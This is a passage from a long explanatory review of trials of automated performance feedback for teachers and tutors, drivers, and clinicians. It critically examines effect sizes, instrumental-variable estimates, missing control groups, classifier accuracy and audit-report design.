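The percentages for teaching compare everyone who was offered the feedback, or reminded of it, with everyone in the comparison group.

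The evidence that students benefited is thin. In the programming course, students whose instructors opened the page completed an estimated 3.5 percentage points more of the second assignment, a difference that was not quite significant, and there was no clear effect on the third. They were also more likely to answer the course survey, which Demszky and colleagues treat as a sign of satisfaction. The ratings did not change significantly, but they had little room to rise, since the comparison group's average was 9.4 out of 10. Polygence students whose mentors were offered feedback were 4% more willing to recommend the programme and 5% more optimistic about their academic future, but no more likely to publish their work or present it at a conference.

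### Being offered feedback and reading it

It would be misleading to compare teachers who opened the feedback with those who didn't, because teachers who open such messages are probably keener to improve in the first place. The programming trial avoided this problem by randomly choosing who received a weekly reminder. Instructors who received it built on students' remarks 0.603 more times an hour than the others, an increase of 7%. But many of them never opened the page, and some of the comparison group did. To estimate the effect of opening it, the researchers in effect used this formula:

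effect of reading = effect of the reminder ÷ extra share of people who read because of it

The reminder raised the share who had opened the page by 53.6 percentage points, so the estimated effect of opening it is 0.603 ÷ 0.536 = 1.125 more uptakes an hour, or 13%. Demszky and colleagues give this figure in their abstract. The estimate is valid only if the email had no effect except through the page, which is plausible because the email contained only a link and two generic sentences. It applies only to instructors who opened the page because of the reminder.

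The effect of offering the feedback is more useful to a school district deciding whether to pay for such a system, while the effect of reading it is more useful to a teacher deciding whether to open the page. The two figures are closer for the mentors, since most of them opened the page and the comparison group couldn't. Dividing their gain of 0.565 an hour by 0.84, the share who opened the page, gives an effect of reading of 0.67 an hour, or about 11%.

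The logs show only that someone opened the feedback page, not that they read it. After the first session, 74% of mentors opened their feedback, but by the eighth and ninth only about 30% did. The effect on their teaching did not fade in the same way, so perhaps they learned the main lesson early. However, neither trial stopped the feedback and continued recording sessions, so it isn't clear that the change in teaching would last without it.

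It is also unclear who benefits most. Mentors who started with below-average uptake improved more than the others, but in the programming course there was a slight tendency for instructors who started low to improve less. Demszky and colleagues suggest that a page reporting no uptake may have discouraged some instructors.

### Why the school trial changed so little else

The Utah teachers asked 4.6 more focusing questions an hour than the comparison group, which averaged 22.6. This effect was larger than in either online trial, and it came from adding to feedback that both groups already had. The researchers expected these questions to increase student talk, student reasoning and uptake, but found no significant change in any of them.

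Interviews with 13 teachers suggest that much of the feedback went unnoticed. Of the seven who had been sent the emails on focusing questions, only three clearly knew about them. One had used the transcript to review her questions and her students' responses, while others confused the emails with TeachFX's ordinary reports. Teachers who saw focusing questions only in the app sometimes mixed them up with its other categories, such as "volleyball" and "ping pong" questions. The interviewees had all answered a survey and volunteered to talk, so teachers in general may have noticed even less.

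Twelve of the 13 complained about errors in the transcripts or trouble getting the app to recognise their voices. Nine said they lacked time, and one said she couldn't read the feedback when it arrived and then forgot about it. Three were wary of being recorded and judged. TeachFX had promised the reports were private, but an instructional coach said teachers still wondered whether principals or parents could see them.

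Low engagement must have weakened the average effect. Teachers who were sent the emails asked 4.6 more questions an hour on average, and dividing that by the 76% who opened at least one, as before, gives about 6 more among those who did. But low engagement can't explain why only focusing questions increased, because every outcome was measured in the same teachers, who had read or ignored the same emails.

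Poor measurement is probably part of the explanation. The program could detect focusing questions from the teacher's words alone, but it needed the students' words to detect uptake and reasoning. The software transcribed only 41% of student talk on average, so the estimates for those two outcomes are very uncertain. Student reasoning was 23% higher in the group with the extra feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10% to +55%. The trial therefore didn't establish whether the feedback led students to reason more.

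The feedback was also narrow, as its emails encouraged teachers to ask a certain kind of question but gave less help with responding to students' answers. Teachers in the comparison group could already see how much they and their students talked, so the extra feedback could add less on that point.

The count of focusing questions was also inaccurate. The model found 55% of the real ones, and 80% of those it flagged were real. If a teacher asked 20, the model would count about 14, of which 11 would be correct. To make sure the weekly email contained good examples, two maths coaches chose them from the questions the model had flagged. The trial therefore tested a partly human service, which would cost more to run than a fully automated one.

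### A live meter and a trial with volunteer tutors

A simpler message can also work, at least while it is on the screen. Demszky, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Feedback on Talk Time Increase Student Engagement?*, tested a "Talk Meter" with 742 tutors who taught maths online to one student at a time. Every 20 minutes it displayed each person's share of the talking. The students' share rose by 13–14%, whether only the tutor saw the meter or both of them did. When only the tutor saw it, this was mainly because tutors talked less. When both saw it, students expressed more mathematical thinking. But the tutors with the meter also received training in how to get students talking, which the comparison group did not, so the training may explain some of the increase.

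In November 2026 the group published another trial of feedback given after lessons, *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026). It studied 1,030 volunteers, mostly high school students, who taught small groups for the SAT maths test in 2024. A third of the tutor assignments came with no feedback. The other tutors received statistics and excerpts from their own sessions, as in M-Powering Teachers, plus suggestions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the transcript. For half of these tutors, the learners also saw how much the group had talked.

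Tutors who were offered feedback drew out learners' ideas 8% more often and built on them 9% more often. Their learners explained their reasoning 15% more often, which is encouraging because the feedback never showed that measure and tutors couldn't raise it simply by repeating learners' words. However, the classifiers detect only whether a tutor or learner made a certain kind of remark, not how good it was. Practice test scores did not change, although a smaller pilot on the same platform had reported an improvement.

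Tutors did about 91% of the talking with or without feedback, and showing learners the figures made no difference. Even a tutor who decides to ask better questions can't make a silent group answer them. In interviews, 10 of 17 tutors said getting learners to engage was their greatest difficulty. One learner pointed out that the figure described the whole group, so talking more himself hardly changed it.

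About a third of the sessions that should have led to feedback didn't, because of a delivery fault and other gaps. Adjusting for this raises the three effects to roughly 10%, 10% and 17%. These are estimates of the effect of delivering the feedback rather than of reading it, since the platform kept no record of who opened it.

The interviews also cast doubt on the usefulness of classified excerpts from a teacher's own lessons, which are central to M-Powering Teachers. Thirteen of the 17 tutors had never acted on theirs, and the platform has since removed them. Fourteen recalled acting on the statistics and 11 on the written suggestions. Three tutors independently said they had stopped asking "any questions?" and started asking what questions learners had. That advice came from the researchers, who had put it in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, and not from the model's analysis of the lessons. A fixed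 tip might have achieved the same change, but the trial had no group that received only fixed tips.

A human coach may be better at turning the figures into advice. Twelve of the 13 Utah interviewees said that a coach, colleague or other person had helped them understand and trust the feedback when they started. Demszky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by another group, *Improving Tutor Discourse Practices via AI-Enhanced Coaching*, in which tutors improved on four of six targeted ways of talking after coaching that drew on automated analysis. By contrast, in another study they describe, there was little evidence that high school English teachers taught differently after receiving automated feedback on their talk, even when they found the feedback accurate and reflected on it at length.

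## Weekly written reports for drivers

A phone can record every trip a driver makes, and two systems developed at the University of Aberdeen use such recordings to write reports in plain sentences. DrivingBeacon, for drivers in the United Kingdom, covers speeding, phone use, and harsh braking and acceleration. Safe Drive Africa, for drivers in Nigeria, sends a weekly report and a short daily tip about traffic law. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (Thompson, Baig and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems and gives results for both.

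The reports summarize driving performance, but one statement in the Nigerian report depends on a trained model that predicts from the driving whether the driver had been drinking.

### From sensors to sentences

The phone's GPS receiver records position and speed, and its motion sensors record braking, acceleration and swerving. A program logs an event whenever a reading crosses a threshold. Safe Drive Africa adjusts some thresholds to the situation. For example, it is more sensitive to harsh braking at high speed (Thompson, Yi and Reiter, 2025, *An End-to-End System for Culturally-Attuned Driving Feedback*).

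A week of driving can produce hundreds of events, far too many for a phone screen, so the program has to choose. Braun, Reiter and Siddharthan (2018), in *SaferDrive*, published the complete rules of an earlier system, which gives each event an importance score between 0 and 1. A speeding event starts at 0.25. It gains up to 0.10 for its length, 0.15 if it happened on a residential street, and up to 0.50 for the amount over the limit. A driver who exceeds the limit by 45 km/h for 300 metres on a residential street therefore scores

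0.25 + 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.75

Braun and colleagues based these numbers on insurers' criteria, police guidance and a driving instructor's advice, not on crash data. They then adjusted the numbers until the scores matched their own judgement and that of several drivers.

SaferDrive also groups events that share a street, a speed limit, a day or a time, producing phrases like "15 times on weekdays on King Street". Grouping makes the feedback easier to act on than a report of a single lapse, because a driver can watch out for a street where the same thing keeps happening.

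DrivingBeacon also selects events by rule, then adds context from a digital map with zones marked around schools, hospitals and other busy places. A report can therefore connect speeding near a school with the danger to children. The rules produce a draft, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) rephrases it under instructions to keep the numbers and the meaning. A short profile of the driver, including age group and preferred style of feedback, affects the tone of the report but not which events it includes.

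Safe Drive Africa produces its two messages separately. For the daily tip, a keyword such as "swerving" retrieves an entry from a collection of Nigerian traffic rules. The developers prompt the language model to copy the law, the fine and the penalty from that entry and to add an explanation and practical advice. They chose keywords over a search by meaning, which might have returned a similar rule that didn't apply. With keywords, the model probably receives the right rule, but someone still has to update the collection when the law changes.

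GPT-4 Turbo drafts the weekly report from the driver's statistics, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini revises it. The prompt is based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's actions depend on their attitudes, what others expect of them and how much control they think they have. It therefore includes instructions to praise safe habits, acknowledge local difficulties such as bad roads, and suggest two or three manageable steps.

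Both designs reflect what people asked for. British drivers wanted an explanation after the trip, without moralising, and considered live alerts distracting. In Nigeria, the researchers surveyed 51 drivers and 29 road-safety agency officials, who blamed unsafe driving partly on poor training and ignorance of the rules. Seventy-eight of the 80 respondents supported an app that would monitor drivers and give them feedback.

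### Tracing a report back to its data

One DrivingBeacon report describes a 12-mile drive on two motorways. Most of its statements have an identifiable source:

| Statement in the report | Source |
|---|---|
| "Your maximum speed reached 86 mph" | Speed measured during the trip |
| This was above the 70 mph limit | Speed-limit data for the road |
| The driver used a phone for about two miles | Detected phone use |
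| There was one harsh braking event and two harsh accelerations | Event counts |
| Using a phone can lead to a fine of up to £1,000 | Legal information added to the event |
| The driver is "a young man" | Age group from the profile; the attributes that Thompson and colleagues list do not include sex |
| The accelerations "suggest a rushed driving style" | An interpretation of two events |

The last statement is the weakest. Two harsh accelerations in 12 miles may mean that the driver was in a hurry, or only that he had to join a motorway twice. The report's advice to leave a few minutes earlier will help only if he was hurrying.

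The language model has more freedom in the Nigerian report. The report's most specific claim comes from the event log: the driver accelerated harshly six times, including once on Ikorodu Road at 07:42 on 11 February 2025. But the report also expresses sympathy for the driver over unpredictable weather and "area boys", street gangs known for demanding money from motorists. The phone's sensors don't detect gangs, and the model mentioned them in response to a prompt that asked for local realities.

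A report can also mislead when every number in it is correct. SaferDrive opens with good news if there is any, because people tend to find positive feedback more credible and may then accept criticism more readily. If speeding falls by 20% while total incidents rise by 50%, the report opens with the fall in speeding. One sample report first congratulates the driver on reducing speeding by more than 10%. It then lists five times the driver went more than 30 mph over the limit and 645 harsh accelerations or brakings, all in one week.

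Simple rules can also produce odd praise. An early version of DrivingBeacon, described in *DRIVINGBEACON* (Baig, Chen and colleagues, 2022), congratulated drivers on any count below five. One sample report mentions a harsh acceleration near a preschool, then continues, "your acceleration counts are less than five, Keep it up!"

### Praise for sobriety that nobody measured

The Nigerian report begins with praise for "maintaining a zero alcohol level". The app uses a classifier, not a breathalyser, to estimate from patterns in a trip whether the driver had been drinking. Researchers trained the classifier on drivers' own daily reports of their alcohol use.

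Thompson and colleagues tested the classifier on 152 trips. The rates they give imply these counts:

| | Classifier detected alcohol | Classifier did not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reported drinking | 19 | 12 |
| Driver reported no drinking | 14 | 107 |

The classifier missed 12 of the 31 trips made after drinking. The app praises drivers when it detects no alcohol, so it could have praised the drivers on those 12 trips. It would also have wrongly advised 14 sober drivers not to drink before driving. The earlier paper, from 2025, described a classifier that caught every alcohol trip in its test set, but the later test was more thorough and had much worse results.

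Comparing the text with its input wouldn't catch this failure of faithfulness, because the statistics passed to the language model presumably listed the alcohol status as negative, as the text did. The error is treating the classifier's guess as a measurement. "The app found no signs of drinking in your trips this week" would be accurate, but it might still reassure someone who had been drinking.

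### Why the Nigerian reports leave out speeding

GPS can measure a car's speed, but a program also needs the speed limit to detect speeding. In the UK, the telematics service that DrivingBeacon uses supplies both. In Nigeria, speed-limit signs were often missing, inconsistent or undocumented, and the developers found no reliable digital source for the limits. Safe Drive Africa therefore gives no feedback on speeding, and its evaluation doesn't count speeding.

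The developers had been less cautious in the 2025 paper. Thompson and colleagues reported 154,230 unsafe events from a pilot with 90 drivers, classified 29.5% of them as speeding, and concluded that drivers widely disregarded posted limits. They lacked dependable data on those limits, so some of these roughly 45,000 events may not have been speeding.

It is right to leave out claims that the data can't support, but drivers who receive a friendly report that never mentions their speed may assume that it was fine. Speeding is one of the main dangers on Nigerian roads, where crashes kill more than 5,000 people a year. The app also leaves out tiredness and phone use, which the people surveyed had raised as dangers, because it can't measure them credibly without extra equipment. A sentence stating what the report doesn't cover would help.

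### Fewer unsafe events, but no control group

The field studies of both systems first recorded drivers without feedback and then introduced the reports. The UK study also continued for three weeks after the reports stopped.

| | DrivingBeacon, UK | Safe Drive Africa, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 30 | 54 |
| Events counted | Speeding, phone use, harsh braking and acceleration | Harsh braking, rapid acceleration, swerving |
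| Unsafe events per km before feedback | 0.4275 | 1.44 |
| During feedback | 0.2270 | 1.16 |
| After feedback stopped | 0.1493 | Not studied |

While drivers received reports, the rate fell by 47% in the UK and by 19% in Nigeria, where 43 of the 54 drivers improved. Both falls are statistically significant, but they don't show which system is better because the two studies counted different events.

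Neither study shows that the text caused the change, because neither had a control group. Other things that changed over the same weeks could also have contributed, such as the weather, the traffic, the routes people drove or how they carried their phones. Regression to the mean is probably a smaller concern, since neither study appears to have picked drivers because they had just driven badly. Drivers knew throughout that researchers were watching them, but they may have taken this more seriously once a weekly message reminded them.

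In the UK, the event rate fell a further 34% after the reports stopped. Thompson and colleagues treat this as consistent with short-term maintenance of the improvement, and it meets this definition of learning if the reports caused the improvement. But drivers who had only kept their new habits would have stayed near 0.23 events per kilometre. The continued fall suggests that something other than the reports may have been lowering the rate all along.

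If the rate had fallen by about 12% every week from the start of the study and the reports had made no difference, the averages for the three periods would have been about 0.43, 0.25 and 0.15, which are close to the real ones. A sudden drop in week five followed by slower improvement would give similar averages, so the reports may still have had an effect. Week-by-week figures could help distinguish the two patterns, but only a control group would show what drivers do without reports.

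The Nigerian study's results cover 54 drivers, but in 2025 the researchers had planned to analyse the 90 then enrolled. If drivers who disliked the feedback were more likely to drop out, the results would make the app look better than it was. Drivers who made more trips during the feedback period did not improve more than others (the correlation was −0.07), though trip counts don't measure how many reports a driver read.

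### Feedback with up to $100

Usage-based insurance offers stronger evidence. Insurers that sell it monitor customers' driving, usually through a phone app, and base prices on it. Many also send customers scores and tips. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues imitated such a programme in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity.

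After six weeks of monitoring, the researchers randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for 12 weeks. The control group was only monitored. The other three groups received text messages with scores from 0 to 100 every Sunday and a safety tip every Monday. They could also earn up to $100 for safe driving. One group received feedback on four behaviours at once, another received a goal for its weakest behaviour, and the third chose its own goal.

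All three groups drove more safely than the control group. They spent 11–13% less time speeding, braked hard 16–21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16–25% less often. The three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Setting a goal for one behaviour at a time, which the researchers had expected to work better, made no clear difference.

The control group's average safety score was 76.2 both before and during the 12 weeks, so these drivers did not steadily improve just because an app was recording them. This makes it a little less likely that monitoring alone explains the results in the UK and Nigeria. However, the 47% fall in the UK is several times larger than most of the effects in this trial, where drivers could also earn money, so it would be surprising if text alone had caused it.

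The control group also shows why drivers' opinions are poor evidence. At the end, 53% of the control drivers who answered the survey agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, though they had received no feedback and their average score hadn't changed. This makes it weaker evidence that all six drivers who tested SaferDrive said it had influenced them.

### A score of 93 that hid a problem

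Phone use did not fall in any of the three groups, probably because of a flaw in the feedback. At the start, drivers averaged 93 for "driver focus", which measured handheld phone use, and 71 for "safe speeds". Anyone who saw these scores would naturally have worked on speed, even though drivers were holding or handling their phones for 6.3% of their driving time and speeding for only 4.0%.

The insurance algorithm scored each behaviour on its own scale, so a 93 for one could be worse than a 71 for another. In the group with assigned goals, the program gave each driver the lowest-scoring behaviour to work on, and only 4% of drivers started with phone use. Ebert and colleagues recommend making the scores comparable before showing them to drivers. A written report could also have solved the problem by showing drivers that they used their phones for almost four minutes of every hour.

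The other improvements mostly lasted through the six weeks after the messages and the chance to earn money ended, so drivers had learned something. All three groups still had higher overall safety scores than the control group and spent less time speeding. Only the group with assigned goals still had a significantly lower rate of hard braking and rapid acceleration, although the other two groups' averages were also below the control group's.

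Every group that received feedback could also earn money, so the trial can't show what the messages would have done alone. More drivers found the money very or extremely helpful (67%) than the text-message feedback (54%) or the tips (49%). On average, the three groups earned only $2.67 more than the control group would have earned for its driving, so the prospect of a reward may have mattered more than the amount.

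### Separating the message from the money

*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024, *JAMA Network Open*) tested feedback and money separately in a trial with customers of a large American insurer, 2,020 of whom finished the seven-week programme. The feedback was a weekly notification comparing the driver's handheld phone use with that of similar customers. Before the trial, the median driver used a handheld phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving.

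| What drivers received | Difference from control, in seconds per hour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 | −51 to 6 |
| Up to $50 at the end, no feedback | −18 | −46 to 10 |
| Feedback and up to $50 at the end | −38 | −69 to −8 |
| Feedback and up to $50 in weekly payments | −56 | −87 to −26 |
| Feedback and up to $100 in weekly payments | −42 | −72 to −13 |

Only the three combinations had a significant effect. Delgado and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that neither feedback nor a delayed payment changed behaviour by itself. The result for feedback alone is compatible with both no effect and a reduction of 51 seconds, which would be larger than two of the three significant reductions. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a reduction of 72 seconds, so it could easily have missed a reduction of 22 seconds.

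The trial doesn't show that feedback works only when drivers are also paid, either, because the group that received both did not do significantly better than the group that received feedback alone (p = .74 after correction for multiple comparisons). The estimated effects of feedback alone and payment alone add up to 40 seconds, close to the 38 seconds for the two together. The simplest reading is that each had a small effect and only the combined effect was large enough to detect. Doubling the weekly payments did not increase the effect.

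None of the improvements remained significant after the programme ended. The quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve even while it was running, while the next quarter responded strongly to weekly payments. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory, but they fit Kluger and DeNisi's view that typical feedback helps least where people need it most. A driver who is far worse than average may see no hope of becoming better than average.

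Another trial the same year gave more encouraging results for feedback without payment. Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, assigned 1,653 insurance customers to five groups for ten weeks. Everyone, including the control group, learned about the risks of handheld phone use. One group also received a phone mount, an exercise in which they committed to change, tips, weekly goals and a competition. Otto (2024) explains in *To get drivers to put down their phones, make it a game* that drivers earned points for reducing their phone use and competed on a weekly leaderboard with people like themselves.

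This group reduced its handheld phone use by 20.5% relative to the control group without being paid to. A group that received the same package plus money reduced its use by 27.6%. Both reductions lasted until monitoring stopped, 25 to 65 days after the programme ended. Payment was therefore not essential, but the whole effect can't be credited to feedback because the package contained much more than information about past driving. It also contained nothing like a DrivingBeacon report.

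### Whether a personal text beats a standard one

Even if feedback works without money, having a program write a new paragraph for each driver may not matter. Drivers do seem to prefer text. In an earlier study that Braun and colleagues describe, 13 of 21 people preferred a written report to a map of incidents or a set of scores. But preferences can depend on whose performance the text describes. The program SkillSum wrote reports for adults with weak reading skills. When a report described somebody else, 92% of participants found it more useful than a standard text, but only 55% preferred it when it described their own performance, and two people became upset.

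The best-known test of a personalised text was a failure. In the STOP trial, which Reiter, Robertson and Osman reported in 2003, a program wrote letters urging smokers to quit, based on each smoker's answers to a questionnaire. More than 2,500 smokers took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive a personalised letter, a standard letter or no letter, and later checked who had stopped smoking:

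| Letter | Stopped smoking |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 3.5% |
| Standard | 4.4% |
| None | 2.6% |

If the three groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the difference between the two letters, so personalising the letter probably didn't make it worse. But there is no sign that it helped. Without the standard-letter group, the researchers would have seen only that 3.5% of smokers quit with a personalised letter and 2.6% with no letter, and might have credited the personalisation.

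Braun and colleagues' 2018 study of their SaferDrive app was too small to show much. Six drivers used the app for four or five weeks. Five of them sped less often per kilometre in the last week than in the first. The sixth drove only two kilometres in the last week and had a very high speeding rate. The planned comparison showed no effect (p > .99). The researchers then replaced final weeks of less than 10 kilometres with the week before, and the improvement became significant (p = .024). Two kilometres is too little to judge anyone's driving, but the researchers chose this rule after seeing the results, so the significant result is weak evidence. The comparison group was five people whose data the researchers had used to build the system, so assignment was not random.

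The 2022 study of DrivingBeacon compared two weekly reports. For four weeks, four drivers received a basic report on speeding, braking and acceleration, and four received a longer one that also covered phone use, nearby schools and the time of each event. Incidents per mile fell from 0.22 to 0.07 with the basic report and from 0.05 to 0.01 with the longer one. Neither fall was statistically significant, nor was the difference between the groups. Baig and colleagues note that drivers with the longer report improved sooner, but those drivers started with less than a quarter of the other group's incidents per mile. With four drivers in each group, one person's long motorway trips could have produced the pattern.

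## Monthly performance summaries for health professionals

Few trials have tested written driving reports, and most of those were small. Medicine has far more evidence on a similar kind of message, which researchers call *audit and feedback*. Someone counts how often a clinician met a standard, such as prescribing the recommended drug, and sends the clinician a performance summary showing the result beside a goal or their peers' average. These summaries rarely involve machine learning because the figures are counts from patient records.

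Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, released its current review of these trials in March 2025, and a 2026 version gives the same results. The review covers 292 studies up to June 2020. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the studies, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests.

### A median of 2.7 points and a mean of 6.2

Cochrane's reviewers compared feedback with no feedback using 558 outcomes from 177 studies. Each outcome is the share of cases in which clinicians did what they were supposed to do. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the improvements ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points. For about a quarter of the outcomes, feedback made no difference or was associated with worse practice. Kluger and DeNisi found a similar but stronger pattern across all kinds of work. The Cochrane reviewers also calculated a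 weighted mean improvement of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

The two averages differ partly because a few large improvements raise a mean but hardly change a median. If feedback improves five practices by 0, 0, 3, 7 and 20 points, the median is 3 and the mean is 6. The real outcomes are skewed in the same direction, with the middle half extending from 2.7 points below the median to 5.9 points above it.

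They also count the studies differently. For the median, every outcome counts once, so a small study that measured ten practices counts ten times. The mean allows for several outcomes coming from one study and gives more weight to studies with a larger *effective sample size*. Patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 patients of different doctors. The usual correction is

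effective sample size = patients ÷ [1 + (patients per doctor − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between patients of the same doctor. With 2,000 patients, 20 doctors and an r of 0.05, the effective sample size is only about 336.

A hospital that wants to predict how feedback will affect one practice should probably look at the median effect and the wide spread around it. The mean is more relevant to a health service that sends feedback on hundreds of practices, because the total gain depends on the occasional large success.

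Neither figure measures the effect of feedback alone, because more than half of the study arms also included education for clinicians and 15% included reminders. Studies with more of these additions found larger effects. The reviewers rated 39% of the studies as being at high risk of bias and had moderate confidence in the mean.

A hospital could easily overestimate the effect of its feedback programme if it only compared results before and after the programme began. *Peer and Patient Feedback to Increase Adherence to Postoperative Opioid Prescribing Guidelines* reports a stepped-wedge trial with 143 surgical clinicians, in which groups started to receive feedback at different times and in random order. Adherence to the guidelines rose by 14.6 points, from 57.2% before the feedback to 71.8% during it. After adjustment, the effect of the feedback was 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.0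 to 8.7). Most of the rise therefore seems to have had other causes, such as a general move towards more careful prescribing. Patients reported no change in their pain.

### Features of the more effective programmes

Cochrane's reviewers then looked for features associated with larger effects. Effects were larger when the feedback described the individual clinician rather than a team, compared them with top performers or a benchmark, and included a plan for improvement. They were also larger when the programme involved a respected colleague, let people discuss the results, or provided someone to help them use the feedback. Clinicians who started from a low level improved more, partly because the same odds ratio gives a smaller percentage-point gain when performance is already high. The review's overall odds ratio of 1.47 would raise a clinician's performance from 50% to about 60%, but from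 90% to only 93%.

Comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers made no significant difference, and neither did the number of measures in the report. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers hadn't expected.

These comparisons are exploratory because nobody assigned the features at random. The studies may have differed in other ways, as with Kluger and DeNisi's findings on praise. For instance, those that sent monthly feedback may have dealt with habits that are unusually hard to change. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback give firmer support to two of the features: including a comparison with peers at all, and helping clinicians find and act on the most important problems.

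### Six changes to an audit report

Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues (2022), in *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, randomised the features themselves. They recruited people who receive reports from five national audits in the UK, on subjects from diabetes to blood transfusion, and showed each of them an extract from a report with realistic but simulated results. The researchers could switch six changes on or off:

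| Change | Report with the change | Report without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Top 25% nationally | National average |
| Format | Text and a graph | Text only |
| Specific actions | Recommendations on who should do what | No recommendations |
| Optional detail | Short messages with links that open explanations | No links |
| Patient voice | Photograph and quotation from a fictional patient | Neither |
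| Less clutter | Only the relevant standard | Extra general text and results on other standards |

Six changes, each either included or left out, allow 2⁶ = 64 versions of the report. The researchers used 32, chosen so that half the participants received each change and no two changes systematically appeared together. They could then estimate the effect of the graph, for example, by comparing everyone who saw one with everyone who didn't, whatever else was in the report. Every participant contributes to all six comparisons, so the design needs far fewer people than six separate trials.

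Apart from time and clicks on the page, all outcomes came from a questionnaire that participants filled in straight after reading. The main outcome was how strongly they intended to meet the audit's standard over the next three months, scored from −3 to +3. None of the six changes had an effect of its own on this score, including the top-performer comparison and the specific actions, which both resemble features that did well in Cochrane's review.

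An average effect of zero can hide effects that depend on the rest of the report. If a graph raises intention by 0.3 in a short report and lowers it by 0.3 in a long one, its average effect will be zero. Wright-Hughes and colleagues found combinations that worked better or worse than the separate effects of their parts would suggest. The graph and the optional detail, for instance, made each other less effective. For clinical staff, predicted intention ranged from 1.22 with the least effective combination to 2.40 with the most effective, which included the graph, specific actions, patient voice and less clutter.

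That range probably exaggerates what good design can achieve. Six changes form 15 pairs, and the researchers also examined how the effects varied with the audit and the reader's role, so some combinations may have ranked highest by chance. The sample also shrank from 1,241 entries to 638. Someone linked to a single general practice had completed the experiment repeatedly to claim £25 vouchers, and the researchers excluded everyone who took part during the five days when this happened.

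Intentions also only weakly predict what clinicians do on a busy ward, and these participants read about results that weren't their own. The experiment was a way to choose combinations to test in real trials, but it doesn't show that any of them improves care.

### Choosing one message for each clinician

Another approach is to vary the message from person to person. The Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group (MPOG), a consortium of American hospitals, sends anaesthesia staff a monthly email about their own cases. *A Scalable Service to Improve Health Care Quality* (Landis-Lewis, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version as a bar chart with roughly 4 to 20 measures, each beside the peer average. The goal is 90% for measures of whether staff followed a recommended step. Everyone's email has the same format, and a reader with little time has to work out which of up to 20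 bars matter.

*Precision feedback* adds a sentence and a small chart at the top about the measure most likely to motivate that person. Landis-Lewis, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Precision feedback*, describe how the software chooses it. First it searches the clinician's figures for four patterns:

- a comparison, which is a gap between the clinician and a goal or benchmark
- a trend, up or down
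- an achievement, when someone who was below the goal or benchmark reaches it
- a loss, when someone who was above it falls below

Each pattern has its own messages, such as "You reached the goal" or "Your performance dropped below the standard". The software then ranks the possible messages by how motivating the pattern is, how surprising it would be and what kind of message the clinician prefers. A wide gap, a steep trend or a first loss counts as surprising, but a message the clinician received last month does not. *A Computable Knowledge Base for Precision Feedback* (Landis-Lewis, 2024) reports that the system scores each possible message and takes the wording from templates. It therefore needs neither a predictive model nor a language model.

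Take an invented anaesthetist with 30 relevant cases a month for each of two measures.

| | January | February | March | Peer average | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the recommended anti-nausea drugs | 77% | 77% | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| Tested recovery from the muscle relaxant | 97% | 93% | 83% | 92% | 90% |

Last month's email opened with her nausea figure, and she likes messages about changes over time. The conceptual paper gives no formula for combining the three factors, so suppose the software scores each out of 3 and adds the scores.

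| Possible message | Motivating pattern | Surprise | Preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea prevention is below the goal | 3 (a gap of 13 points) | 0 (same as last month) | 1 | 4 |
| Muscle tests have dropped below the goal | 2 (a loss, but a gap of only 7 points) | 3 (first loss, steep fall) | 3 | 8 |

The email features the message about muscle tests mainly because the information is new to her. But in March she missed the recommended step for seven patients on the nausea measure and five on the muscle-test measure, so the email draws her attention to the smaller problem. If her muscle tests stay at 83%, that result will soon no longer be new to her, and the email may feature the nausea message again.

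The drop could also be due to chance. If her true rate were still 93%, she would miss five or more tests out of 30 about one month in 20. An email with 20 such measures would contain, on average, about one drop like this every month by chance, and software that looks for surprises would tend to put it first. Landis-Lewis and colleagues don't include the number of cases among the factors they use to define surprise, although a sample email in MPOG's *ASPIRE Collaborative Meeting* (2025) is based on only about 30 cases a month. If the drop was due to chance, her figure would probably recover in April whether or not she read the message.

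The sample email begins, "You may have an opportunity to improve", names the measure, and links to the reasons for it. It deliberately leaves out advice on how to improve, because Landis-Lewis and colleagues define feedback as information about past performance and treat advice as separate. This separation may be a mistake, at least for clinicians who already know their figures are low, since action plans were associated with larger effects in Cochrane's review.

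### What anaesthesia staff preferred

The case for personalised messages depends on people having different preferences. *Exploring Anesthesia Provider Preferences for Precision Feedback* (Landis-Lewis, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 35 anaesthesia staff to choose among printed emails about invented results on nausea prevention. In the four scenarios, performance had risen to a high level, fallen to a low one, stayed high or stayed low. The emails for each scenario showed one month or several, compared the reader with peers or a goal, and used a bar chart or another format.

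Participants made different choices from one another, but each tended to make the same kind of choice throughout. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, they scored 0.85 when choosing between one month and several, and 0.80 when choosing the format. They rated how much their preferred messages would likely benefit their practice at 4.27 out of 5.

The consistency suggests that these are real preferences rather than random picks, so no single format would please everyone. The study didn't measure whether people improve more with the format they like. The high rating is unsurprising because participants were rating messages they had just chosen. Preferences may also change when the bad news is real, as they did for the adults who read SkillSum's reports on their own reading skills. Landis-Lewis and colleagues describe a related problem in their conceptual paper, where clinicians may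 prefer praise while the hospital wants them to work on their weakest measures.

### The trial against the standard email

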